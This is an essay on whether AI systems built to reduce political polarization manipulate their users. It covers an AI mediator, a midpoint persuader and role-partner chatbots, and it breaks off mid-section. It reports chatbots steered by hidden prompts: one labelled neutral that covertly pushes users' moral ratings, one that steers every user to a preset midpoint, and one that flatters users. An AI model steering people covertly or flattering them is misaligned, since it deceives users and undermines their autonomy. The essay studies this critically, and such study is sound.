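# When an AI persuades people toward civic consensus, is it manipulation?

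## What the question asks

Most people object to manipulation, but philosophers disagree about what makes it objectionable. This disagreement now matters in practice because researchers are building AI systems meant to bring divided people closer together. Some of these systems draft statements that opposing groups can accept. Others use arguments to move individuals toward the middle of a dispute, or speak as a member of a political party so that people come to see that party differently. The good intentions of their makers do not settle whether these systems manipulate the people who use them.

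In December 2024, Walter (2025) studied conversations of this kind among 393 American adults for *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*. Participants were first asked what the next administration should do about aid to Ukraine, on a scale from 1 (stop all support) through 4 (keep support at its current level) to 7 (do whatever it takes to help Ukraine win). Each then talked for six minutes with a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model.

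Ruth, an invented participant, picked 6, a large increase. The chatbot asks for her reasons and tells her straight away that the current level is best. It adds that the United States has already provided about $175 billion, that more support could draw NATO into a wider conflict with a nuclear power, and that more than two years of fighting have not brought Ukraine close to a decisive victory. Carl, also invented, picked 2, a large cut. The same chatbot tells him that American aid comes to about 0.35% of one year's GDP, and that instability in Europe would hurt a market that bought $347 billion of American exports in 2022. In Walter's notes for the model, the argument about the $175 billion begins "We pay a lot", and the one about the share of GDP begins "We don't pay all that much". Walter reports that every argument passed a fact-check. The two figures are compatible because the dollar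 sum covers total support up to November 2024, while the percentage covers only bilateral aid allocated up to June of that year.

Ruth knows that she is talking to an AI and which option it favours. She has not seen the system prompt, the instructions Walter gave the model beforehand. In it he told the model to bring everyone to option 4, gave it one set of arguments for people like her and another for people like Carl, and required that participants like it by the end. About a third of the people who talked to this chatbot ended nearer the middle, compared with 9% of those who talked to a control chatbot. If Ruth now moves from 6 to 5, has the chatbot manipulated her?

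Ruth's chatbot disclosed which side it was on, but a chatbot can conceal that too. In the experiment behind *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), the chatbot's instructions described it as an ethics coach "with neutral position". They also directed it to push people's ratings of an immoral act up if they started low and down if they started high, without telling them which direction it was pushing.

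### Influence and its kinds

Influence, the broadest term here, is anything one party does that changes what another believes, feels or does. Rational persuasion is influence by reasons, evidence and arguments that the person can weigh for herself. Coercion changes her options instead, usually through a threat so serious that nobody could reasonably expect her to resist. Manipulation is influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that people usually find objectionable.

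The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in March 2026, lists everyday examples. Irving wants Tonya to do one thing, but she plans to do another. He might make her feel guilty, exaggerate the advantages of his choice, nag her, warn her that her friends will reject her, or make her doubt her own judgment until she relies on his. She can refuse in every case, and he never offers her a good argument.

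However, manipulation must be more than influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion. Someone who dresses up for a job interview makes an impression on the interviewer without giving much of a reason, and it would be odd to call that manipulation. The accounts disagree about what else the definition needs.

The chatbot did not coerce Ruth, since it had nothing to threaten her with. Whether it used rational persuasion depends on the definition. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) classes an AI's output as rationally persuasive if it is likely to convince people by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It classes output as manipulative if it exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. By these definitions, Ruth's chatbot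 looks like a rational persuader.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) builds on the same taxonomy for tests at Google DeepMind, but adds that rational persuasion relies on transparent goals. Ruth's chatbot then no longer counts as rational persuasion. It doesn't clearly count as manipulation either, which the paper defines as deliberately bypassing or weakening a person's capacity to reason. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives a definition common among experts, under which manipulation means influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. That definition would plausibly include Ruth's chatbot. Three reasonable definitions therefore give three different results for one short conversation, and the report calls the distinction contentious in practice.

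Mixed cases are harder still to classify. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* gives the example of a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise and also shames the client about his body. The word "persuasion" is also ambiguous, since some writers use it to include manipulation and others use it only for rational influence. Calling a chatbot a persuader therefore leaves open which kind of influence it uses.

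### Identifying manipulation and judging it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two questions that people treat as one in ordinary talk. The identification question is which forms of influence are manipulative. The evaluation question is when manipulation is wrong, and why. In Ruth's case, identification depends on facts about the prompt, the arguments and how she came to change her answer. Evaluation depends on whether she has a complaint, how serious it is, and what could outweigh it. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), which offers a taxonomy of emotional manipulation by chatbots, also takes up identification before evaluation.

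How we define manipulation limits how we can judge it, and vice versa. Suppose someone defines manipulation as all influence other than coercion and rational persuasion, and adds that manipulation is always wrong. Then dressing up for an interview is wrong, and so are many appeals to the Golden Rule, which work by asking people to imagine how something would feel. Few people will accept that, so either the definition must be narrower or the judgment less strict.

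Within those limits, the chatbot might manipulate Ruth and still act permissibly, if manipulation is only a pro tanto wrong, meaning wrong in one respect that stronger considerations can outweigh. It might also do harm without manipulating her. For example, a person can give someone excellent reasons to feed a child a nutritious meal when neither knows the child is allergic to it.

Ruth's change of answer doesn't settle either question. Akbulut's team call their measure of changed minds "persuasive efficacy" and avoid the word "manipulative" because people may have responded to manipulative cues, legitimate ones, or both.

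Philosophers call a definition of manipulation moralised if it makes manipulation wrongful influence, in the way that murder is wrongful homicide. Such a definition would settle nothing about Ruth. Before anyone could say whether the chatbot manipulated her, they would have to know whether it wronged her, which is what they hoped the concept would help them find out. A defender and a critic of the chatbot could agree about every line of the transcript and the system prompt, still disagree about whether it wronged her and therefore about whether it manipulated her, and have nothing left to investigate. The philosopher Allen Wood prefers a non-moralised sense for this reason, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records. He wants the word to pick out objective facts about a situation, which can then serve as reasons for condemning or approving it.

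Akbulut and colleagues come close to the shortcut of defining manipulation as wrongful influence. They use "manipulation" and "harmful manipulation" interchangeably, and they hold that manipulation always involves process harm, which lies in how the influence works, whatever its outcome. This convention is sensible for people who test a model before release, when nobody can yet observe the outcomes, but it rules out by definition that some well-meant manipulation harms nobody. Their definition is still more useful than "wrongful influence" because it includes something one can look for, the circumvention of reasoning. That feature helps explain why manipulation has a bad reputation without making wrongness part of the meaning.

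Removing all disapproval from the word does not help either. Some evolutionary psychologists use "manipulation" more or less as a synonym for influence. In that sense the chatbot certainly manipulated Ruth, and so does a friend who recommends a film to her. The definition has to pick out a feature of the influence that people have some reason to mind and can check for without first deciding that the influence is wrong.

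### Four things called consensus

Developers and researchers in this field talk of consensus, common ground and depolarization, and the words cover four different results.

Agreement on a policy means that people endorse the same option or the same statement. An AI mediator, which reads a group's opinions and drafts a text its members can endorse, is designed to produce agreement. Moderation means that individual positions move toward the middle of a scale, and Walter measured it as distance from option 4. A system can produce either without the other. If Ruth moves from 6 to 5 and Carl from 2 to 3, both have become more moderate, but she still wants more aid and he still wants less. If every citizen chose 7, they would agree completely, but none of them would be moderate. Walter acknowledges that the midpoint is a convention. He observes that most people favour depolarization until someone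 names the position where everybody should end up. On his scale, the midpoint was also an actual policy, the status quo.

Political scientists distinguish issue polarization (how far apart people's positions are, or how far apart people believe them to be) from hostility between sides, which they call affective polarization (how much warmer people feel toward their own side than toward the other). The two do not reliably move together. Argyle et al. (2025) found that persuasive messages moderated some people's attitudes but had weaker and inconsistent effects on how they treated their opponents. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), chatbots with a party identity lowered hostility while participants' own views on the issue hardly moved. Some of that drop came from people cooling toward their own party rather than warming toward the other. Hruschka and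 Appel (2026) found that chatbots moderated people's most polarized views by arguing against them, and that chatbots with a more receptive manner reduced hostility more. A conversation's tone may therefore affect hostility in a way that its arguments do not.

Consensus can also mean agreement about facts. Bengio and colleagues list a study of 2,190 people in which short conversations with an AI lowered belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 percentage points. Agreement about facts may leave a policy dispute unchanged. Ruth and Carl could each learn both figures, the $175 billion and the 0.35%, and still disagree about whether that is a lot of money.

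The differences matter because Ruth's possible complaints depend on which result the chatbot produces. Whatever her politics, she has reason to want a false belief corrected, but she has no such general reason to want her views moved to the midpoint of a scale that somebody else drew up.

### "Beneficent" and "aligned"

Influence is beneficent when the people behind it intend it to do good, either to the person they influence or to society. These aims can diverge. *The Hidden Puppet Master* notes that a model nudging a user away from a considered personal choice may benefit the population and still be paternalistic toward that user. Walter describes lower polarization as a contribution to a public good, so the benefit he has in mind goes to the country, and Ruth shares in it as a citizen.

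A good intention does not settle the identification question, because a person can be tricked for her own good. It does not settle the evaluation question either. The long dispute over nudges, small changes in how a choice is presented that steer people toward better decisions, continued after their defenders pointed out that people benefit from them.

An AI system is "aligned" if it reliably pursues the aims its makers or users intend. Walter's chatbot was aligned with Walter to the extent that it followed its prompt. A chatbot could follow a prompt just as closely for someone who wanted Ruth at 7 and Carl at 1, and Walter warns that geopolitical adversaries might use the same techniques to increase polarization.

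*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) gives the word a narrower and more technical meaning. A sender wants a receiver to adopt some view. The sender's success is the shift in the receiver's belief,

J = μ_T − μ_0,

where μ_0 is how far the receiver holds the preferred view before the exchange and μ_T is how far she holds it afterwards. Aligned persuasion makes J as large as possible while a separate alignment score, L, stays at or above a chosen threshold L_0. The score depends on a list of eleven misaligned strategies, among them threats, social punishment and the impersonation of an authority. A system that does well on this test has mostly kept away from the tactics on the list. But somebody had to draw up the list, and to do so they needed a view about which tactics are illegitimate. The formula also places no condition on what the sender wants the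 receiver to believe.

### The main accounts of manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys several kinds of answers that philosophers give to the identification question. One is that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning or makes it work worse. A closely related view is that manipulation is influence the person is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Trickery accounts say that the manipulator leads someone into a faulty mental state, such as a false belief, misplaced guilt or attention fixed on the wrong thing. Pressure accounts say that the manipulator makes refusal unpleasant or gives it bad consequences, as nagging and emotional blackmail do, but stops short of coercion. For Michael Klenk, manipulation depends on the influencer's attitude, and someone manipulates when they choose a method of influence without caring whether it shows the other person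 any reasons. Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen deny that any set of necessary and sufficient conditions fits every case. Cohen also thinks manipulation comes in degrees, so Ruth's conversation could be somewhat manipulative.

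## Three kinds of AI built to bring people closer together

These accounts concern different parts of an exchange, so applying them to an AI system requires knowing its instructions, what its users knew and what changed afterwards. Researchers have published much of this information for three kinds of system: the mediator, which drafts statements for a group; the midpoint persuader, such as Ruth's chatbot, which argues with one person at a time; and the role partner, which speaks as a member of a political party.

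### The mediator

The best-known mediator is the Habermas Machine, which a team at Google DeepMind built and tested with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*). The team named it after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who proposed that rational people would agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions. They modelled it on caucus mediation, in which a mediator meets each side privately before proposing something that everyone might accept. Group members write to the machine and read what it drafts, but never talk to each other.

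A round on one question takes about fifteen minutes. Suppose five people are considering whether to lower the voting age to 16, one of the questions the team used.

1. Each person spends five minutes writing down her opinion in private, usually with reasons. The average opinion ran to 65 words.
2. A language model reads all five opinions and drafts a large number of candidate group statements, for example 32.
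3. A second model predicts how much each person would agree with each candidate, going by what she wrote. The system turns these predictions into a ranking for every member.
4. A voting rule combines the five predicted rankings and selects the candidates that the members will see.
5. The members rate and rank these statements themselves. The same voting rule, now working on real rankings, picks the winner.
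6. Each member writes a private critique of the winning statement. The machine drafts new statements from the opinions, the first winner and the critiques, and the members vote again. Finally they choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The machine therefore runs an election among simulated voters before it shows anything to the real ones. It counts the votes with the Schulze method, a form of ranked-choice voting in which a candidate wins if it beats every other candidate head to head. If none does, the method compares chains of pairwise victories.

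Under this rule, one member of the majority who prefers a compromise can change the result. Suppose three of the five members want to lower the voting age and two do not. The machine has drafted one statement for lowering it, one against, and a compromise that lowers it for local elections only. If all three supporters like the first statement best, it beats each of the others by three votes to two. But if one supporter prefers the compromise, it beats the first statement by three to two, because both opponents would rather have the compromise than a full change. The compromise also beats the statement against any change, because all three supporters prefer it.

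According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, a later essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the simulated election contributed more than any other part of the system to how strongly groups endorsed the statements. Designers can also change the voting rule and could, for example, give minorities extra weight. A 2022 forerunner of the machine tried several rules, including one that considered only the most dissatisfied member. The predictions are harder to get right. If the second model misreads people who write in non-standard English, their simulated votes will be wrong.

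To compare the machine with people, Tessler's team formed 75 groups of six and randomly made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators were not professionals, but they had some training and could earn a generous bonus for each statement the group preferred. Group members saw one statement from the machine and one from the human mediator, and preferred the machine's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and length raises ratings, but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no difference in how fairly the two kinds of statement summarised the group's opinions or in whether they included the minority's view.

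The human mediators did not go through a round of critiques. In the experiments that included this round, members preferred the revised statement to the first winner in 64% to 68% of cases. They might have liked it better just because they had put more work into it. To test this, the team ran another experiment in which everyone wrote critiques, but some of the new statements came from a version of the machine that had not seen the critiques. Members ranked the statements higher when the machine had used their critiques.

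The researchers trained the machine to write statements that people endorse. They did not train it to change people's minds, but it did. Before and after the session, participants rated how far they agreed with a short position such as "Taxes are too high". If four members of a group agree and one disagrees, the group's agreement is 80% minus 20%, or 60 points. This measure rose by about eight points on average, and in the first of three large samples the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Participants themselves reported more modest changes. They said their view had moved closer to the group's in 30% of rounds and had not changed in 60%.

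Reading what other people think does not seem to produce this convergence by itself. When Tessler and colleagues had 372 people rate each other's opinions instead of group statements, agreement within the groups did not change. But convergence was similar in rounds where a human mediator's statement had beaten the machine's, so the cause may be this form of mediation rather than anything particular to AI.

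A machine that aims at endorsement might simply write what the majority thinks. To check, the team used a model that converts text into numbers, and placed every opinion and every group statement on a line running from disagreement to agreement. They then asked which mixture of minority and majority opinion best reproduced the position of the statement:

s = w · m + (1 − w) · M.

Here s is the statement's position, m and M are the positions of the minority and the majority, and w is the weight on the minority's position. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. In the first statements w was 0.29, equal to their share, and in the revised statements it rose to 0.36.

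Although the texts gave the minority slightly more than its share, participants tended to move toward the majority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%, and the average position shifted toward the majority's. People who had read more statements on the majority's side were no more likely to move that way, so the number of such statements does not seem to explain the shift.

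The team also organised a small online citizens' assembly in April and May 2023, with 200 people who matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, class and region. All the groups discussed the same nine questions, so the team could see whether separate groups moved in the same direction. There was some evidence that they did on five questions. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. The researchers also tested whether a political slant in the machine's statements could explain the shifts. They found no statistically significant link between the slant of the statements and the direction in which groups moved, though a sample of this size could miss a weak one.

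Participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements. The machine does not check facts, so a group with ill-informed opinions can get an ill-informed statement back. A full citizens' assembly reduces this risk by letting members question experts, but this assembly skipped that stage.

Other developers have built AI facilitators that intervene in live conversations. Tessler's team mentions earlier tools that suggest calmer wording for heated political messages, or that join a discussion and reduce the gender imbalance in participation. These tools change how people talk to each other, whereas the Habermas Machine replaces the conversation with an exchange of drafts and comments.

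### The midpoint persuader

Ruth's conversation follows the first of Walter's two experiments. Of its 811 participants, 393 talked to the depolarizing chatbot and 418 to a control chatbot. Walter left out people who already favoured the current level of aid, because the chatbot would have had no position to move them toward.

He estimates that polarization fell by about 20 percentage points. On the seven-point scale, this means people who talked to the depolarizing chatbot moved 0.39 of a point further toward option 4 than the control group. Most of them, 62%, did not change their answer. Liberals and conservatives were about equally likely to move.

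Walter later contacted the same people under a different account name. He redesigned the survey and added unrelated questions so that it would look like a new study. About 70% took part, on average 29 days after the conversation, and the effect was still statistically significant. People who had only been trying to please the researcher would have had little reason to repeat their new answer.

Walter designed the control chatbot so that both groups would spend six minutes discussing Ukraine with an AI. He calls it neutral, but he instructed it to make participants feel validated and to send them away with "stronger confidence in their chosen stance". He also told it to supply facts that supported their side and to avoid any question that might make them reconsider. If Ruth had been in this group, she would have heard six minutes of reasons for a large increase in aid.

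The two groups could therefore differ because the depolarizing chatbot drew people toward the middle or because the control chatbot kept them away from it. Walter's figures suggest that most of the difference came from the depolarizing chatbot. In the control group, 9.1% of people moved toward the middle and 6.7% moved away, while the gap between the average liberal and the average conservative hardly changed, going from 1.80 to 1.84 points. Among those who talked to the depolarizing chatbot, the gap shrank from 1.86 to 1.58. The control chatbot does not appear to have driven people apart, but it may have stopped some who would have softened their view after an open conversation. We cannot tell from the experiment how many.

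The same problem is more serious for some of the other results. People who talked to the depolarizing chatbot trusted it less, enjoyed the conversation less and were slightly less certain of their opinion afterward than the control group. Since Walter had told the control chatbot to agree with people and build up their confidence, these differences may be due as much to its flattery as to the depolarizing chatbot's persuasion.

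Walter prints the full instructions for both chatbots in an appendix. He told Ruth's chatbot to make clear that it considered the moderate position best, and that it was offering arguments rather than asking for her opinion. He told it neither to reveal nor to hide that it was steering everyone to the same point and had a second set of arguments for people like Carl. The prompt describes the model as a "skilled, neutral persuader". It also sets fallback targets for people who would not accept 4. The chatbot was to move someone at 7 to at least 6, and someone at 1 to at least 2. It was to end the conversation only once it knew that the participant was convinced and would choose option 4.

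In August 2025 Walter ran a second experiment to test whether an AI does this job better than older methods. The topic was whether the United States should admit fewer immigrants each year. In one group, 287 people talked to a chatbot of the same kind. In another, 283 people talked to a human participant from the other side of the issue, who could earn a $1 bonus for changing their partner's mind. Walter told these persuaders to move their partner toward the middle without lying or revealing that this was their goal. A third group of 277 people read the ten arguments the persuaders received, five in favour of immigration and five for reducing it.

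The text did at least as well as the conversations. Readers moved 0.24 of a point toward the middle, compared with 0.14 for people who talked to the chatbot and 0.10 for those who talked to a person, a change too small to distinguish from zero. Walter describes all three as reducing polarization by roughly 10 percentage points because he found no significant difference between them in people's final positions. But in an analysis that adjusted for starting positions, both kinds of conversation did slightly worse than the text. It is safest to conclude that the chatbot showed no advantage over a page of arguments for both sides.

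This experiment had no untreated group, so part of the roughly 10-point effect may be noise. Some people answer carelessly or forget what they chose the first time, and because nobody in the sample started at the midpoint, such random changes will tend to look like moderation. The first experiment had a control group that would have shown this.

Participants found the chatbot more enjoyable than either alternative and thought it dealt better with their concerns, but neither rating predicted who changed their answers. Walter concludes that people changed their answers because they learned something, especially when they trusted the source, but his evidence about learning is shaky. In one regression, people who reported learning more moved further toward the middle, by 0.024 of a point for every ten points on the learning scale. In another, people who reported learning more ended up further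 from the middle, by almost the same amount. These results contradict each other, and their matching size suggests that one of them has the learning scale reversed. Both also rely on what people reported after the conversation, so they would be weak evidence about causes even if they agreed.

Neither experiment reduced hostility much. In the first, participants understood people who disagreed with them somewhat better, but did not like them more or believe they shared more moral values. In the second, the chatbot raised participants' belief in shared moral values by about three points out of 100, but did not improve their understanding. Participants in all three groups gave about the same amount of money to someone from the other side.

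Walter's chatbot tried to win an argument, but a chatbot can disagree in other ways. In *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel varied how a chatbot disagreed with people's most polarized political views. Across two experiments, 1,035 Americans discussed one of four topics, such as gun regulation or aid to Ukraine. One version of the chatbot was firm and direct. A second was receptive, hedging its claims, acknowledging the other person's points and avoiding flat contradiction. A third added active listening, such as asking questions and paraphrasing. A control group had a pleasant chat about something non-political, which is a cleaner comparison than a chatbot that reinforces people's opinions.

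Both the firm and the receptive versions moderated people's views. The receptive version also reduced hostility and left people more aware of the limits of their knowledge and more willing to have similar conversations with both people and AI. Participants knew throughout that they were talking to an AI, but they learned only at the end that the researchers had varied its style. Hruschka and Appel limited their aim to disagreements within the range of democratic debate because they do not think anyone should seek a compromise with racist or sexist positions.

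### The role partner

*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* reports an experiment in which 1,983 Democrats and Republicans each chose a political issue that mattered to them and wrote down their position on it. A language model summarized the position in one sentence, which the participant could correct. A chatbot running on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, then replied to what the participant had written, and each sent the other up to four messages.

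The researchers set the chatbot's party and its stance separately. The two are rarely separate in real conversations, because someone's party usually predicts many of their views. If Ruth is a Democrat who wants more aid for Ukraine, her chatbot might be a Democrat or a Republican, and either one might agree or disagree with her. The chatbot always opened with the same formula, for example "From the viewpoint of many Republicans, I agree with you."

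The researchers randomly assigned her to one of the four chatbots. That assignment determined whether the chatbot agreed or disagreed, and the researchers did not first find out how many Republicans share her view. The disagreeing versions also had an aim that the opening line doesn't mention. Their prompt said that people overestimate how much they agree with their own party and underestimate how much they agree with the other, and it instructed the model to "change this misperception".

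The main results come from thermometer ratings, on which people rate their warmth toward each party from 0 to 100. Before the conversation, participants rated their own party an average of 47.5 points higher than the other. The baseline for comparison was meeting a member of their own party who agreed with them. Relative to that baseline, meeting an opponent who agreed narrowed the gap by 5.3 points, mainly because people warmed to the other party, while meeting a fellow party member who disagreed narrowed it by 3.1 points, mainly because people cooled toward their own. Meeting an opponent who disagreed also seemed to narrow the gap, but this effect disappeared among the 1,456 people who had correctly recognised the chatbot's stance.

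The conversations also changed how far apart people thought the two parties were on their chosen issue. Participants judged how each party would respond to the model's one-sentence summary of their own opinion. Those who had talked to an opponent who agreed with them put the parties 9.6 points closer together, on a 100-point scale, than the baseline group did. For those who had talked to a member of their own party who disagreed with them, the difference was 4.6 points. Participants' own positions did not shift in any condition. The researchers did not check the judgments against what party members really think, so it is unclear whether they became more accurate.

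The baseline raises a question like the one about Walter's control chatbot. Everyone in this experiment talked to a chatbot, and the comparison group's chatbot shared both their party and their opinion. If such a conversation makes people more partisan, some of the measured reduction is really an increase in the comparison group. The researchers chose this baseline because people mostly discuss politics with those who agree with them, so the experiment compares the other conversations with an ordinary one rather than with no conversation.

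When 1,627 participants answered the questions again at least four weeks later, nearly all the differences between the groups had disappeared. The only one left was that people who had met a disagreeing member of their own party still saw that party as further from their own position. The conversations that narrowed the gap were also less satisfying than the baseline and left people with less trust in AI.

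Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, gave their role partner a simpler instruction, which was to answer as a typical member of the other party. They did not script the chatbot's positions. They asked participants to learn how the other side thinks about the environment or immigration. They call these conversations synthetic contact because the chatbot stands in for a person the participant would rather avoid. They tested 3,960 Democrats and Republicans across five studies.

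The first study measured how strong this avoidance is. Participants repeatedly chose between talking with an opponent for three minutes and reflecting on their own death for some number of minutes. After each choice, the researchers adjusted the length of the reflection based on what the participant had picked, until the two options seemed equally unpleasant.

The measure was the longest time each person would agree to reflect on death to avoid the conversation. It came to 9.65 minutes with a human opponent and 5.06 minutes with an AI playing one.

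In the second study, 500 people first estimated how a typical member of the other party would answer six questions about the environment. Democrats badly misjudged Republicans. They thought the average Republican opposed environmentally friendly products, when the average Republican moderately favours them. After ten minutes with the chatbot, participants' estimates were 0.39 points closer to the truth on a five-point scale, and their warmth toward the other party had risen by 4.3 points out of 100.

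The chatbots achieved this although they were inaccurate themselves. On the same six questions, the Republican chatbot scored 3.08, while real Republicans averaged 3.73. The Democratic chatbot scored 4.58, while real Democrats averaged 4.15. Lira Luttges and colleagues explain that a chatbot only has to be less wrong than the person talking to it. That fits the Democrats, whose estimate of Republicans was further from the truth than the Republican chatbot's score. It fits the Republicans less well, because their estimates of Democrats started out closer to the truth than the Democratic chatbot's score and still improved a little. This study also had no control group, so the evidence for the gain in accuracy is weaker than the evidence for the gain in warmth, which the team confirmed in randomised experiments.

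In the first of these, Democrats who had talked to a Republican chatbot rated Republicans 29 out of 100. Two other groups, one that had debated cats and dogs with a chatbot and one that had played Space Invaders, each rated them 17. Talking to a friendly AI was evidently not enough to raise the rating. When the researchers had another model rate the conversations, the political chatbots differed most from the others in how often they contradicted a stereotype about their party, and less in friendliness and empathy.

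In another experiment, on behaviour, 1,069 people spent five minutes with a chatbot, then had to choose between a short conversation with a real opponent and a short reflection on their own death, and do what they had chosen. Among those who had talked to a chatbot playing an opponent, 67% chose the conversation, compared with 61% of those who had discussed cats and dogs. In the final study, the effect on warmth fell from almost ten points immediately after the chatbot conversation to about one point a week later, too little to distinguish from zero. When the team combined this follow-up with an earlier one, a small effect remained, mostly among the strongest partisans.

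The table sets the systems side by side, with the listening chatbot next to the midpoint persuader because both argue against the user.

| System | What it aims at | What it says | What users know | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator, Tessler and colleagues | A statement that the whole group will endorse | Drafts that combine the members' opinions, revised after their critiques | An algorithm writes the statements | Agreement within groups rises by about eight points |
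| Midpoint persuader, Walter | Everyone at the middle of the scale | Arguments against the user's side, chosen from two sets | It is an AI that thinks the moderate option is best; they do not see its prompt | Positions move toward the middle, still detectable after a month; hostility hardly changes |
| Listening opponent, Hruschka and Appel | Less extreme views and less hostility | Counterarguments with questions and acknowledgement | It is an AI; they learn about the different styles afterwards | Views moderate, and people feel warmer toward opponents |
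| Role partner with an assigned stance, *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* | A different picture of the two parties | Agreement or disagreement "from the viewpoint of many" party members | It is a chatbot representing a party | Feelings about the parties and the perceived distance between them; nearly all of it fades within about a month |
| Role partner as a typical opponent, Lira Luttges and colleagues | More warmth and fewer misperceptions | Whatever the model produces as a typical party member | It is an AI representing the other party | Warmth rises and estimates improve; most of the warmth fades within a week |

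## The view that manipulation damages a person's reasoning

These systems all work mainly by giving people something to think about, such as an argument, a draft, or a report of what the other side believes. One long-standing view of manipulation counts this in their favour. It holds that influence is legitimate when it leaves the decision to a person's own judgment, and that interfering with that judgment is manipulation.

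Suppose someone offers Ruth a good argument against increasing aid to Ukraine. She can check it, compare it with other things she knows, and reject it if it fails. Akbulut and colleagues include this in their definition of rational persuasion, which succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's own scrutiny. Ruth can therefore refuse to be persuaded, and she is more likely to do so when the argument is bad than when it is good.

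In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (2023), the philosopher Hugh Breakey gives two reasons why this respects her autonomy. First, Ruth can reason and may know things the persuader doesn't, so arguing with her treats her as someone who might be right. Second, the proper purpose of her reasoning is to govern her own life, so even someone who reasons much better than she does has no right to settle her opinions for her. The second reason matters more for AI, since a chatbot may well know more about the war than Ruth does.

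*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives people who care about welfare more than autonomy another reason to object to manipulation. It replaces people's choices about their own lives with the choices of outsiders, who usually know less about those lives. This reason is weaker for foreign aid, because Ruth has no inside knowledge of it and most of the consequences fall on others. She does know her own values, including how much she wants her country to spend on defending another one, but her complaint, if she has one, rests mostly on autonomy.

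### From bypassing reason to exploiting it

The simplest version of this view is that manipulation bypasses deliberation altogether. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with subliminal advertising as people imagine it, where a hidden message to drink Coke makes someone buy one without thinking. Real subliminal messages probably have little such effect, but they would clearly be manipulative if they worked this way. The philosopher Eric Cave describes a related kind of influence, which engages motives the person isn't conscious of having.

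By this standard, none of Irving's tactics would be manipulation. When he makes Tonya feel guilty, she thinks about what she owes him and then decides. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) does say that a chatbot that guilt-trips someone into donating to charity bypasses their reason, but only by using "bypassing" loosely. The same paper points out that people accept a lot of testimony without conscious reasoning, and nobody thinks a stranger who tells us the time has manipulated us. One could say instead that manipulation escapes conscious attention, but that is the separate view that manipulation is hidden influence, which has its own difficulties.

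Joseph Raz allows that a manipulated person still deliberates, but wrote that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". On this version of the view, the manipulator introduces non-rational influences into the person's thinking, so guilt trips count as manipulation. But so do many things that seem harmless. A graphic picture of a smoker's lungs may tell a smoker nothing new and work entirely through fear and disgust, and appeals to the Golden Rule often work through feeling too. The view must therefore either define bypassing reason as switching it off, which excludes guilt trips, or define it as adding any non-rational influence, which includes such health warnings.

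Defenders can reply that some emotions are responses to reasons. Fear is the right response to a real danger, and a smoker who can recite the death rate without alarm has arguably not taken it in. If so, the picture helps him reason. The encyclopedia's answer is that we then have to say which emotional appeals are manipulative, which is nearly the question we started with. That is true, but the reply still makes the question easier. A guilt trip and a warning about smoking both use emotion, and to tell them apart we can ask whether Tonya has anything to feel guilty about and whether smoking is dangerous. More generally, we can ask whether the influence leaves the person responding better or worse to the facts.

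Jason Hanna suggests that at least some manipulation consists in intentionally using non-rational means that "affect the target's deliberation for the worse". By this standard, the health warning is acceptable and the guilt trip is not. However, we need to know what the person's deliberation is being compared with. Dowding and Oprea (2024), in *Manipulation in politics and public policy*, complain that many philosophical accounts overlook how far actual people fall short of the rational ideal. If Ruth formed her opinion from one headline, six minutes of accurate facts about the cost of aid may leave her reasoning better than before, but worse than a balanced summary would have. Hanna's suggestion also covers only non-rational means, so it is hard to apply to someone who uses nothing but true statements and sound inferences.

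Moti Gorin removes that restriction. He describes manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons", which need not bypass or subvert anyone's rationality. We can understand influence as tracking reasons if it would change when the reasons changed. A doctor who recommends a drug because it works would stop recommending it if new trials went badly, whereas a salesman on commission would keep recommending it and look for other arguments. Both might cite the same trials to a patient today, but only the doctor's advice tracks the reasons for taking the drug.

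Massimo Renzo (2025) argues that a manipulator intentionally interferes with a person's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she falls short. The manipulator can do this by using her own reasoning. Renzo's earlier paper, *Manipulation and liability to defensive harm* (2021), outlines the idea with a case in which Al dislikes Clint and gives Bianca overwhelming but false evidence that Clint is about to set off a bomb. Bianca reasons well from this evidence and concludes that she must kill him. Her reasons for attacking Clint are merely apparent, so following them carefully makes her more likely to go wrong. If Al instead drugged her or hit her on the head, he would not be manipulating her, because he would not be using her reasoning at all.

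Renzo thinks people can also fall short by doing the right thing for the wrong reason. His example is someone who is persuaded to support an anti-discrimination policy only because it will impress the boss.

### What happens to autonomy

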